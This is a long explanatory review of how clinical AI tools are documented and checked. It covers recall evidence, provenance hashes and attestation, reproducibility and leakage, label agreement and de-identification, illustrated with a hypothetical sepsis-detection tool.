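Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two cases in their study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
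| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A completeness score would group the first two rows together because the field has an entry in both. Of the 723 devices in those rows, 4.1 percent were later recalled, compared with 7.2 percent of the devices with a blank field, so a blank does somewhat predict recalls. But devices whose makers reported having no study were recalled at least as often as those with a blank, and they would have received the full score for this field. Whether a study existed predicted recalls better than whether the field was filled in. If the FDA had required an entry for every device, all 903 would have had the same score, so it could not have helped predict which would be recalled.

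Even this evidence is uncertain. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features, the estimated risk of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices with a blank as for those with a reported study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. Their standard for evidence of higher risk was lenient, requiring a probability of at least 80 percent. Whether a product combined software with hardware mattered much more, as 12.1 percent of combined products had a recall, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software.

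Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because somebody has to notice the problem first. A sepsis tool could miss a third of cases at a small hospital and never be recalled because nobody noticed. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Large companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units and so have more customers to report faults.

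Better measures of failure are scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials linked to 1,357 authorised AI devices and found them for 34, three of which had trials measuring outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. They relied on links from the FDA's summary pages, so they may have missed some trials, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* calls for long-term studies that connect regulatory data with performance after release. Researchers could score the completeness of each product's documents on the day of its release, then follow the product for several years, testing it at intervals on patients from hospitals that had no part in its development. They could then see whether the score predicts a drop in performance better than two simpler facts: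 whether anyone had tested the product on patients and whether it includes hardware. The study would need to be large or to track a more common failure than recall, since Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalled devices. It should also include some developers who had to reach 100 percent to release their products, because a score may predict failure when developers have no stake in it but stop doing so once a release depends on it.

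## What linking documents to data and model versions can prove

A statement that was right about last year's model but is wrong about this year's still gets full credit in a completeness score. Provenance binding can catch such statements. The developer links each statement in a disclosure document to the recorded event and the exact file behind it, so software can detect when the file has changed but the statement has not.

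### Files, steps and responsible parties

Imanov and colleagues adopt a W3C scheme in which activities (processing steps) use some entities (usually files) and generate others, and agents are responsible for the activities.

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who spots what looks like a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She retrieves the record of how the chart was made. It shows that the chart was drawn from a table of regional figures, which was compiled from a government dataset and a list of regions. Derek, who works for a company called Chart Generators, was responsible for both steps. The blogger now knows where a mistake could have occurred and whom to ask, but not whether there is one.

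Under this scheme, revising a file creates a new entity. Versions 3 and 4 of the sepsis company's notes therefore have separate histories, and a statement about one does not automatically apply to the other.

TeMLM applies the scheme to eight types of event. The last column traces the sepsis tool through them.

| Event | What the developer logs | The sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Source system, query, time, filters, output hash | The company copies ward notes and billing codes from Hospital A |
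| De-identification | Method version, search patterns, share of notes reviewed by hand, output hash | A program removes names, and a person checks a sample |
| Normalisation | Text-processing rules, language filters, output hash | A script tidies the notes into a standard form |
| Labelling | Guideline version, labellers, rule for settling disagreements, agreement figures | Billing codes determine which patients count as having had sepsis |
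| Split and sampling | Whether the split is by patient or visit, random seed, leakage results | The company sets aside a fifth of the patients for testing |
| Training run | Settings, code version, computing environment, saved models | The run produces the model file |
| Evaluation run | Dataset version, definitions of the measures, confidence intervals, error audit | The tool catches 85 of 100 cases |
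| Release | Licence, documents, signed hashes, withdrawal policy | The company sends the tool to Hospital B |

The company links its best figure, 85 in 100, to its source by adding the evaluation run's identifier to that line of the model card. A reviewer can then trace the figure back through the evaluation and the test notes to the labels, where she finds the company's weakest assumption, its reliance on billing codes.

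Every file along the way needs a hash, because someone can edit a file without changing a name like "notes-v3". Imanov and colleagues ask for hashes of data (including label sets), code and models, but their minimum fields include an output hash only for the first three events. A company that logged just the minimum could replace its file of sepsis labels without changing the labelling entry. This is probably an oversight, and one extra field would correct it.

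### One changed script

Suppose the company's normalisation script has always deleted the contents of template fields as clutter. An engineer learns that Hospital B's nurses record fevers in such a field, changes the script to keep the contents, and reruns every later step. The table shows the result, with invented hashes cut to four characters. (SHA-256, a common type of hash, has 64.)

| File | Hash before | Hash after |
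|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Notes without names | b290 | b290 |
| Normalisation script | 04fd | **e6a3** |
| Normalised notes | 91d7 | **3b58** |
| Sepsis labels | 5ae0 | 5ae0 |
| List of training and test patients | c83b | c83b |
| Model | 2f96 | **d417** |
| Test results | 68aa | **1ce5** |

A computer can follow the links to list the statements in the card that are now stale, including the 85 in 100 figure, the false-alarm rate and the results by age group. The leakage figures are also stale. Each group still has the same patients, but the notes now contain template text that may make them look more alike. The statements about where the notes came from and how the company defined sepsis are still current.

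A stale statement may still be true. The new model might also catch 85 of 100 cases, but nobody will know until the company tests it.

If the engineer only corrects a spelling mistake in one of the script's comments, the script's hash changes but it still produces the same normalised notes, so the card's statements still hold.

A comparison of hashes can still miss a loss of privacy. The card's statement about removing names refers to the file of notes without names, which has not changed, so the computer would not flag the statement. But the old script deleted the template fields, along with any names the removal program had missed in them, and the new script passes those names on to the model. The training data is now less private even though the statement is still true of its file, and a person would have to notice that.

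### What a matching hash proves

If Hospital B computes the hash of its model file and the result matches the hash in the company's log, that is very strong evidence that the hospital has the file the log refers to. The match doesn't show that the model works well or that the log is accurate. If the company tested the tool on 60 patients but logged 600, a hash of the log could show that the entry hadn't been changed since, but not that it was false.

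Having the right file also doesn't prove that the hospital is running it. Hospital B's server might still load last year's model from another folder, or its IT staff might have raised the threshold for a flag in a separate settings file. To rule this out, the hospital's software would have to compute the hashes of the model and settings it has loaded, and somebody would have to compare them with those of the release.

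An outsider cannot recompute the hash of Hospital A's notes because the notes are confidential. But publishing the hash still commits the company to one set of notes, so an auditor who later gets access can check that the company is showing her the notes it used at the time and not a cleaned-up set.

### Signatures, timestamps and attestation

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. A company computes the signature from the file's hash using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company can't easily deny later that the record is its own, but the record may still be false, for example if an employee signed off a privacy check that never took place.

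An independent timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, because an outside party has signed its hash together with the time. If the company timestamps its definition of sepsis before it runs the test, it can't change the definition afterwards to improve the score. But it could timestamp five definitions and reveal only the one that scores best, unless it has to disclose how many it timestamped.

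In *SMART*, Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) put hashes of clinical model cards on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each time somebody creates, reviews, publishes or withdraws a card, the ledger permanently records the action and that person's role. The researchers tried five attacks by an insider with special privileges, and the system blocked four. In the fifth, the insider gave another account a role it should not have had and used it to forge an action. This attack worked but left a public trace.

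The ledger protects a card's history but doesn't verify that its contents are true. Lohachab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently confirms the performance figures. They cite the Epic sepsis model, whose developer reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent testers found 0.63, and a blockchain record of the developer's figures would not have revealed the discrepancy.

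Hardware attestation deals with part of this problem. Some chips have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot tamper with, and the chip can sign a statement about which program ran there. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses such chips to make model cards and datasheets verifiable. If the sepsis company ran its evaluation this way, the chip would sign the hashes of the model and the test notes together with the result, so the company could not report 95 in 100 when the program had computed 85.

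Purely mathematical proofs can do something similar without special hardware, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite one that took 72 seconds for a single pass through about 262,000 records, even though the model was far simpler than most modern ones.

A buyer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know what the signed program does. Attestation also can't show where the data came from. If the company left the difficult patients out of its test file, the chip would sign a misleading score, and the signature would still be valid. Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the chip's signature with certificates from trusted outsiders. For instance, a group of hospitals could assemble a set of test notes and sign its hash, and every sepsis company could run its tool on those notes.

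### Three working designs

Developers have built versions of this record-keeping for different stages of a tool's life. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers development. Its software, AIPassport, connects tools that many programmers already use to track code, data and experiments. It uses the W3C scheme and automatically hashes the scripts, inputs and outputs of each step. The passport can also record the experience of the people who prepared the data, such as the radiologists who outlined tumours.

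Kalokyri and colleagues tested the software in a European prostate cancer project with data from more than 14,300 patients, where it tracked a model that outlines suspected tumours on MRI scans. This proof of concept showed that the software could record the steps of a real medical project, from converting the scans to registering the finished model. They write that it reduces manual effort, but report no timings and no comparison with a team working without it. The software does not yet monitor models in use.

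Two design choices weaken the passport as safety evidence. To keep the record small, it covers only the model the developers finally chose, not all their training runs. If a company trained 40 models and released the one with the best test score, that score would probably overstate the model's performance, and a reader of the passport could not tell. The software also uses MD5, an old hash function. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so it is adequate for detecting accidental changes but not fraud.

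HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* covers AI systems after release. The guide describes how to mark data in a patient's record that AI produced or influenced, using FHIR, HL7's widely used standard for exchanging health records. A short label shows that AI was involved. A fuller provenance entry can name the system and its version, link to its model card, and record the prompt and who checked the output.

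The main benefit is that when a model proves faulty, a hospital can search for every record the model contributed to. For the sepsis tool, this would work better for false alarms than for missed cases, because a missed case leaves no entry to label unless the tool records a score for every patient it reads. The guide also depends on accurate declarations. HL7 states that the system producing the data declares AI involvement, and that detecting undeclared AI is outside the guide's scope.

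The guide is still unfinished. In December 2025 it was about to go to a ballot of HL7's members, according to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a blog post on the project. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a developers' meeting, reports that the guide's editors were still working through the comments in August 2026. They have since made the label compulsory for anyone following the guide. A working copy from late October 2026 or later is headed "STU 1" (first standard for trial use) but carries a notice that it is not an authorised publication. HL7 had apparently not released an official version by early December.

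Health Samurai describes a German product, already in use at two practices with about ten doctors, that turns dictation into entries in the patient's record. A doctor approves each entry, and the software saves it with its provenance.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising AI agents that arrange care, for example by finding a nursing-home place for a patient leaving hospital. The system checks each proposed action against the hospital's rules and records the decision in a ledger. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if somebody alters entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 51.

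Wu and colleagues call this tamper evidence rather than immutability, because an administrator with enough access could delete the most recent entries or replace the whole ledger along with the software that checks it. To address this, they require the hospital to send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals, so a forged ledger would have to match a hash that the forger cannot change.

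In a laboratory test, checking a ledger of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. The researchers also planted five kinds of fault in proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient information. The system caught 91 percent of them in artificial records and 87 percent in records from real patients. They derived the faults from the system's own rules, so it may do worse with mistakes nobody anticipated. It has not yet run in live care.

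None of the three designs covers the whole path from a tool's training data to a patient. Ideally, Hospital B could trace the flag on the patient in bed 12 to the model version that raised it, and then to the notes used to train that version. An HL7 provenance entry could link the flag to the model version, and a passport could link that version to its training notes, if both identified the model by the same hash. A version number alone would be less reliable, because a supplier can use the same number for two different files.

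### Tools built on a hosted model

All these methods work best when the company has the model file. Suppose version 4 of the sepsis tool sends each note to a large language model that another firm runs on its own servers. The sepsis company never receives the model, so it can't compute a hash of it. The supplier could then replace the model, and every hash in the company's log would still match.

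The company can record what it controls, including the prompt, the settings and its own code. It can also request a dated version of the model and log the name. Wu and colleagues did this in their test, running the agent on a model with the date 17 March 2026 in its name. A dated name is much better than "latest version", but the company still has to trust the supplier not to change the model under that name.

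Regular testing gives some independent evidence. The company could keep the notes of 50 patients whose sepsis the tool has caught before and rerun the tool on them every night. If an update made the tool miss one in 20 of the patients it used to catch, the test would have about a 92 percent chance of showing at least one miss. With only 20 patients, the chance would be 64 percent. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the company would first need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

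Attestation could provide stronger evidence if the supplier cooperated. Duddu and colleagues propose an "inference card", a signed record that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. With it, the supplier could show that the model with the agreed hash had processed the note, without revealing the model itself. But the supplier would have to run the model on suitable hardware, and a small medical company may not have the bargaining power to insist on that.

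The problem is greater for products that use several models in a row, and the HL7 guide gives no instructions for such chains. The German product saves the transcript from its speech-recognition model as a separate item with its own provenance before a language model extracts the medical details. If a wrong dose appears in a patient's record, the practice can at least check whether the transcript already contained it.

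When the supplier announces a new version, the company has to treat it as a change to its own product. Wu and colleagues require a new entry for the changed component and regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything has broken. This is sensible, but they used a single model throughout, so they have not tested a switch.

### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer of AI that the FDA regulates as a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one.

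*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) identifies three practical requirements: the plan must limit what may change, specify tests for each type of change, and connect updates to monitoring so that a fall in real-world performance triggers action.

A plan for the sepsis tool might allow the company to retrain the model once a year on notes from new hospitals, but not to extend it to children. Each new version would have to catch at least 85 of 100 cases in a fixed test, including among patients over 80, without raising more false alarms than the previous version. The company would then issue a new card and tell the hospitals. If a hospital's monthly count of missed cases rose above an agreed level, the company would have to investigate.

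An inspector can compare the changes the plan allows with the changes the provenance record shows the company made. Without the record, she would have to take the company's word that it had kept to the plan. If she had only the record, she could see that the engineer had changed the normalisation script, but not whether anybody had agreed to such changes.

Even a good plan can't keep every hospital on the same version. Hospital A might install version 4 in March and Hospital B in June. In Lohachab and colleagues' system, someone in the publisher role has to withdraw the old card before the developer can create its linked successor. Hospital B would therefore spend three months using a tool whose card was marked as withdrawn. It would be better to keep both cards active until the last hospital had switched.

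A hosted model is hard to cover in such a plan because the supplier decides what to change and may not disclose it. The sepsis company can promise to test each new version, but it can't describe the change beforehand. It could commit to staying on one dated version until the next has passed its tests, but this works only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

### The cost of keeping records

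The main practical objection to provenance binding is that it takes work. Imanov and colleagues accept that adding it to older systems can be expensive, and they leave measuring that cost to future research. They write that this research should also look for tasks that software could do, such as filling in datasheet fields from the logs of programs that move and convert data.

The limited evidence suggests that the computing takes little time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, all the checking and logging took less than 1 percent of the time for each transaction, most of which was spent waiting for the language model. Programming can be quick too. The developer of the German product said he planned the work with an AI agent in about an hour and finished it in a day. But he was adding records of outputs to a product that already used FHIR, which is much easier than reconstructing how somebody trained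 a model.

Both systems still require people's time. With Kalokyri and colleagues' software, a developer still has to write down the model's purpose, its risks and any ethical concerns, which would matter more to a safety reviewer than the version of a software library. Wu and colleagues warn that every rule and threshold in their system needs an owner, a review schedule and a decision about when to retire it. The hospital has to pay someone to do that work, although the software can record it.

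Automatic capture also can't log steps taken before it was installed. Suppose the company trained the sepsis tool four years ago, the engineer has left and somebody has overwritten the script. The company could hash the files it still has, start the record from today and mark the earlier steps as unknown. That would be honest and take little work, but it would fail TeMLM because TeMLM requires every mandatory field to be complete. A manager who needed a perfect score might therefore prefer to have someone write a plausible history from memory.

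## Whether disclosures make clinical results reproducible

Provenance binding can show Hospital B where the company's figure of 85 in 100 came from. Whether anyone else could get the same figure depends on what they try to reproduce. They might rerun the company's code on Hospital A's notes, repeat its method on another hospital's notes, or check whether a different but reasonable analysis leads to the same clinical conclusion, that wards miss fewer cases with the tool.

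| Kind of reproduction | Documentation needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | Code, software versions, settings and the exact list of training and test patients | Hospital A's notes |
| Repeating the method | Rules for choosing patients, defining sepsis, preparing notes and scoring results | The other hospital's notes |
| Reaching the same conclusion | Every choice that could have gone another way, and the reasons for it | Hospital A's notes, and ideally other hospitals' |

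In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) treat rerunning the original analysis as the foundation for other checks on a result. Suppose a tool reportedly caught 85 of 100 cases at Hospital A but only 70 of 100 at Hospital B. If nobody could reproduce the Hospital A figure, it would be hard to tell whether the patients differed or the original figure was wrong. They insist less on a result holding everywhere, since a model can be valuable even if it works only for certain patients.

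### Rerunning published work

Exact reruns are possible when one team controls the data and the software. *EHR2Trace* (2026) describes a system that prepares health records for AI and tracks its inputs with hashes. Its developers built an artificial dataset four times, varying the order of the inputs and the number of parallel processes, and each build produced the same 60 files, byte for byte.

Outsiders can seldom reproduce published clinical AI results. Wu, Wu and Sun searched about 2,600 papers on healthcare AI from 2018 to 2024 and estimated that 74 percent used private data or did not share code. The true share may be lower, because their search looked for the names of well-known public datasets and missed others. In a sample of 30 papers, the search found that 33 percent used public data, while a manual check found 50 percent.

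Researchers who share code often leave out what others need to rerun it. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined 3,967 studies of clinical prediction models and found that 12.2 percent shared code. They used a language model to assess 380 of the code collections. Only 21.6 percent specified the versions of the other software they relied on, and 37.1 percent included any data, even a sample. Among papers that share both code and data, estimates of the proportion that others can reproduce range from 17 to 82 percent, according to *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*.

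Missing data seem to be a bigger obstacle to reproducing results than vague documentation. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 20 papers based on a US cancer registry, along with the registry's data. The agent wrote its own code and reproduced 77.4 percent of the papers' 2,190 claims. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the original. Of the 420 claims the agent could not reproduce, 59.8 percent failed because of problems with the data and 11.2 percent because the paper had not described the analysis precisely enough.

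These studies analyzed cancer statistics and did not test AI models, but they show that even public data can become unavailable. The registry dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, and researchers can no longer recover some of the earlier patient groups exactly. A hash would reveal that the file had changed, but it would not restore the Detroit data.

Documentation clearly helps people reproduce results once they have the data. In *The reliability of replications*, a social-science experiment, teams tried to reproduce a published result. Teams with fuller information about the original methods came within 1 percent of the original figure 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.1 percent for teams with less.

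If a tool relies on another firm's hosted model, even its developer may be unable to rerun a test exactly. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the researchers saved the commercial models' outputs with their hashes so that others could recalculate the scores without calling the models again.

An outsider therefore can't rerun the sepsis company's test from the disclosures alone, but the disclosures could help an auditor inside Hospital A run the company's code on the original notes and report whether it gives 85.

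### What reporting guidelines require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist covers what researchers should include in a paper, such as details of the data sources, the participants and the analysis. Its glossary specifies that no participant should appear in both the training and the test data.

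The checklist also asks researchers to describe the availability of their data and code. Read literally, this lets them comply by writing that neither is available. The item on code may still encourage sharing. Sounack and colleagues found that 29.7 percent of the 2025 studies citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8 percent of those citing the original 2015 guideline, whose checklist had no such item. But researchers who choose the newer guideline may already be more inclined to share.

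In *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) plan an extension that sets out what shared code should contain. They accept that full reproducibility usually depends on the data as well. When privacy prevents sharing the data, they suggest supplying artificial data so that others can at least check that the code runs.

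Imanov and colleagues have a different complaint, that such guidelines do not specify a format. Two studies can both report how they split their data, but in ways that cannot be compared. TeMLM's standard fields would help with this, whether or not the studies share their data.

### Leakage between training and test data

A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the original test. One of the most serious is leakage, which inflates a model's score. Imanov and colleagues measure it by finding the most similar training note for each test note, then counting the test notes for which that similarity reaches a chosen threshold, *t*:

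*L*(*t*) = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of test notes. Each *J* is 1 if the closest training note has a similarity of at least *t*, and 0 otherwise.

One way to measure the similarity of two notes is to divide the number of different words they share by the number of different words across both. If each note has 40 different words and they share 30, there are 50 different words across both, so the similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. This pair would count as overlapping at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.70.

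Applied to the 74,700 test notes in the TeMLM example, the paper's illustrative rates (which it also gives for a different measure) work out as follows:

| Threshold | Share of test notes | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.2% | About 4,630 |
| 0.50 | 1.5% | About 1,120 |
| 0.70 | 0.6% | About 450 |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | About 150 |

A company that reported only the last row would seem to have almost no leakage, but a threshold of 0.85 could miss a note that a nurse had copied from the day before and extended by a paragraph. A threshold of 0.30 might match two notes about unrelated patients just because they use the same template. Imanov and colleagues therefore suggest reporting several thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, although their own example uses only one of these. The developer should also name the similarity measure, because 0.7 may mean something quite different on another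 measure.

If the scan finds every leaked note, a leakage rate of 0.2 percent can inflate the model's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a scan that compares wording can miss a patient whose notes appear in both the training and test sets. Two of her notes may share few words but mention the same rare illness, from which the model could recognise her.

Splitting the data by patient keeps the same patient's notes from appearing in both the training and test sets. Suppose a patient has ten notes and a company sets aside a random fifth of all notes for testing. The chance that her notes end up in both sets is about 89 percent. If the company sets aside a fifth of the patients instead, the chance is zero.

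How the data is split can have a large effect on a model's score. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings of 42 people. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the model scored 0.105 when they split the data by recording. When they kept each person's recordings together, it scored −0.037, slightly worse than guessing the average.

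A search for duplicate images can miss patients who appear in both the training and test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a widely used collection of brain-tumour scans. The researchers could trace only 201 of its 1,600 test images to their original source, but for 192 of those, the training data included another image of the same patient.

Some leaks escape both checks. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also studied one blood sample from each of 59 people, with 22,277 gene-activity measurements per sample. When they used everyone's diagnosis to choose the most predictive measurements before splitting the data into training and test sets, the score rose from 0.711 to 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No patient or sample appeared twice, so TeMLM's leakage rate could have been zero. A provenance record could have exposed the problem if it showed that the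 selection came before the split.

### Agreement about labels

A test also depends on whether the labels are right. TeMLM requires developers who use human labellers to report how far they agree, for example with Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers and allows for agreement by chance. Suppose two doctors each reread the notes of the same 100 patients and decide who had sepsis:

| | Second doctor: sepsis | Second doctor: no sepsis |
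|---|---|---|
| First doctor: sepsis | 12 | 8 |
| First doctor: no sepsis | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 patients, which sounds good. But each doctor diagnoses sepsis in 20 percent of patients, so if they did so at random they would still agree 68 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

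A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The doctors' kappa of 0.5 is only moderate, mainly because they agreed on only 12 of the 28 patients whom at least one of them diagnosed with sepsis. With so few patients, the figure is also imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Billing codes are no better, but the company can't run this test on them because it receives only one code per hospital stay. Even if two billing clerks agreed perfectly, they might only be applying the same payment rules. The code also doesn't record when the sepsis began, which matters for a tool meant to give early warning. A rerun with the same codes would give 85 every time and wouldn't reveal these weaknesses.

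### The pipeline as the unit of reproducibility

Many groups can't share clinical notes, so Imanov and colleagues argue that others should reproduce "the pipeline and its disclosures" instead of the dataset. Hospital B could apply the company's documented steps to its own notes. If its result differed, the documents would help it trace the difference to the labels, the templates or the patients.

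There is some evidence that pipelines can be reused across hospital datasets. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 12 published algorithms so that all of them could run on two collections of hospital records. It then compared how the algorithms ranked across the two collections and two types of prediction task. Between 76 and 92 percent of pairs of algorithms kept the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But a method can rank first at both hospitals and still miss too many patients at one of them. Pollet and McDermott acknowledge that two collections are a small sample.

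The study also relied on a common data format and working code, which are a stronger basis for reproducing results than written descriptions. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) reports that researchers have struggled to replicate published results exactly, even with access to MIMIC, a public collection of intensive care records. Differences in results typically came from how each team filtered the data and decided which patients to include.

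Disclosure can be enough to repeat a method without the original data, provided that it includes the code and the exact rules for choosing and labelling patients. Tracing a difference in results to its cause is harder. If Hospital B gets 70 in 100, the documents may show that it defined sepsis differently from Hospital A, used different templates and had older patients, but not how much each difference contributed. Hospital B could measure some of this by changing one step at a time on its own notes, but only Hospital A could check how its own result depended on the billing codes.

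### Fully Open Meditron

A team at EPFL instead released nearly everything. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) describes the team's family of medical language models, which first appeared in May 2026 as Fully Open Meditron. The team started with five general-purpose models whose developers had already published their training data and code, and trained them further on about 534,000 medical questions and answers.

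Some of the questions came from public collections. An AI model wrote the rest, basing them on those collections, clinical guidelines and cases that doctors had invented. The model also wrote the answers. When a multiple-choice question had a known answer, the model had eight attempts to reach it, and the team dropped the question if all eight failed.

The largest model's average score on five medical tests rose from 48.35 to 54.56 percent. MedGemma-27B, a Google model whose training data is not public, scored 63.75 percent, so the open model closed 40 percent of the gap. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the starting model, because when the team applied its method to Gemma, which Google used to build MedGemma, the resulting model scored 58.65 percent.

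Open data let outsiders check whether test questions leaked into the training data. The team removed 4,197 of 600,361 training examples because they resembled test questions, using a similarity threshold it chose itself. Sceptics can scan the published data with a stricter threshold. With TeMLM's public bundle, they would have to accept the developer's figures.

Outsiders can also find bad training examples. A clinician rejected 10 of 60 examples from an earlier version. The team then changed its method, but two AI judges still flagged problems in roughly a tenth of the examples they sampled from the final version.

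Open models also need versioned documentation. The *Fully Open Meditron* project page (LiGHT Lab, EPFL, 2026) still gives the May results, in which the largest model's score rose from 47.2 to 53.8 percent and the questions drew on 46,469 guidelines. The revised paper gives 14,192 guidelines. Anyone who quotes a score for the model needs to specify the version.

Many of the guidelines' licences did not allow republication, so the team released the questions it had generated, a list of sources and the code for collecting them. Results also vary slightly between runs. More importantly, the project used no patient data, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that the models are not intended for clinical use. The project shows that a team can openly release a medical model built from public and artificial text, but a company that trained its tool on ward notes could not simply do the same.

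In EPFL's announcement, Theimer-Lienhard argues that nobody would trust a clinician whose training they couldn't verify. But a hospital verifies a doctor's training by checking certificates and references, not by repeating the training. TeMLM's approach is closer to this, but it is weaker because the developer issues its own certificates.

### Reaching the same conclusion

Two people can reach different conclusions from the same data without making any errors. On HealthBench, which grades written answers to health questions, the EPFL team's version of Gemma beat MedGemma by 1.4 points. Its answers were also longer, and after an adjustment for length it trailed MedGemma by 2.2 points. Which model a reader considers better depends on whether they think the adjustment is fair.

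Liu and colleagues looked for such choices in the cancer papers. Their agent took the 579 findings it had fully reproduced, changed one decision at a time, such as which patients to include, and reran the analysis. It flagged a possible major change to the conclusion for 55 findings, or 9.5 percent. Experts reviewed ten flagged cases and judged that nine did not establish a real change and the tenth needed further study. This is encouraging, but the test excluded the findings that the agent couldn't reproduce, which may be less robust.

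For the sepsis tool, the agent might replace the billing codes with doctors' diagnoses, or leave out patients who were already taking antibiotics. Both analyses require the notes. A reader with only the datasheet can suspect that the figure of 85 would be lower with a different definition of sepsis, but can't find out by how much.

Disclosure without data therefore lets people question a clinical conclusion but not test it. The company could publish the results of the alternative analyses, but readers would have to trust those as well. Hospital B can do somewhat better by having doctors diagnose a sample of its own patients and checking whether the tool still looks useful when the doctors' diagnoses replace the billing codes.

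## How well remaining privacy risk can be measured

Outsiders can't rerun the sepsis company's test because Hospital A's notes describe real patients. A hospital can share notes more widely after de-identification, which means removing the details that show who the patients are. Some privacy risk usually remains, and TeMLM asks developers to measure it, but a single score can hide three separate risks.

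| Risk | What an attacker uses | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers left in the text | A name or number that the software missed | People read a random sample of notes |
| Re-identification from the clinical story | Facts such as a job, an injury or a rare diagnosis | A team tries to match notes to people |
| Memorisation | The trained model | A team prompts the model and looks for patients' details |

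TeMLM's residual-risk metric covers only identifiers left in the text. TeMLM's model card has a general entry for privacy risks, but none of its release metrics measures the risk of re-identification from the story the text tells or of memorisation by the model.

### How software removes identifiers

*Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (2019) describes de-identification as finding identifiers and then replacing them with suitable substitutes. Fixed rules work well for phone numbers and dates in standard formats, but names need software that uses the surrounding words, since "May" can be a patient's name or a month.

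Current tools combine several methods. The one described in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) uses rules, a model trained on clinical notes, and a language model that runs inside the hospital. The tool detected 94 to 99 percent of identifying details in three test collections. Detecting more of them usually meant also deleting more ordinary text.

Many of the identifiers that software fails to find are specific to one institution. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*) tested software on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best-balanced language model found 96 percent of them. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were items such as "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation, or the name of a building. When the researchers added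 such categories to the model's instructions, it missed only 13 of this kind. They wrote the new instructions after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

The annotators had missed local identifiers too. The language models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. The researchers then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. On those notes, the model's measured recall (the share of identifiers it found) with its original instructions fell from 97.2 to 84.7 percent. The model had not changed, but the accuracy of any recall figure depends on the answer key. The fall would be smaller across the whole collection, since these were the notes with the most disagreement.

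### Two legal tests

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, most dates, record numbers and any other unique characteristic or code. Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of re-identification is acceptably low.

According to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), Safe Harbor reduces legal risk because the law sets the standard, but it can remove facts that researchers need, such as a patient's full postcode. The protection an expert requires depends on the context. The same notes might be safe enough for ten named researchers in a locked system but not for a public website.

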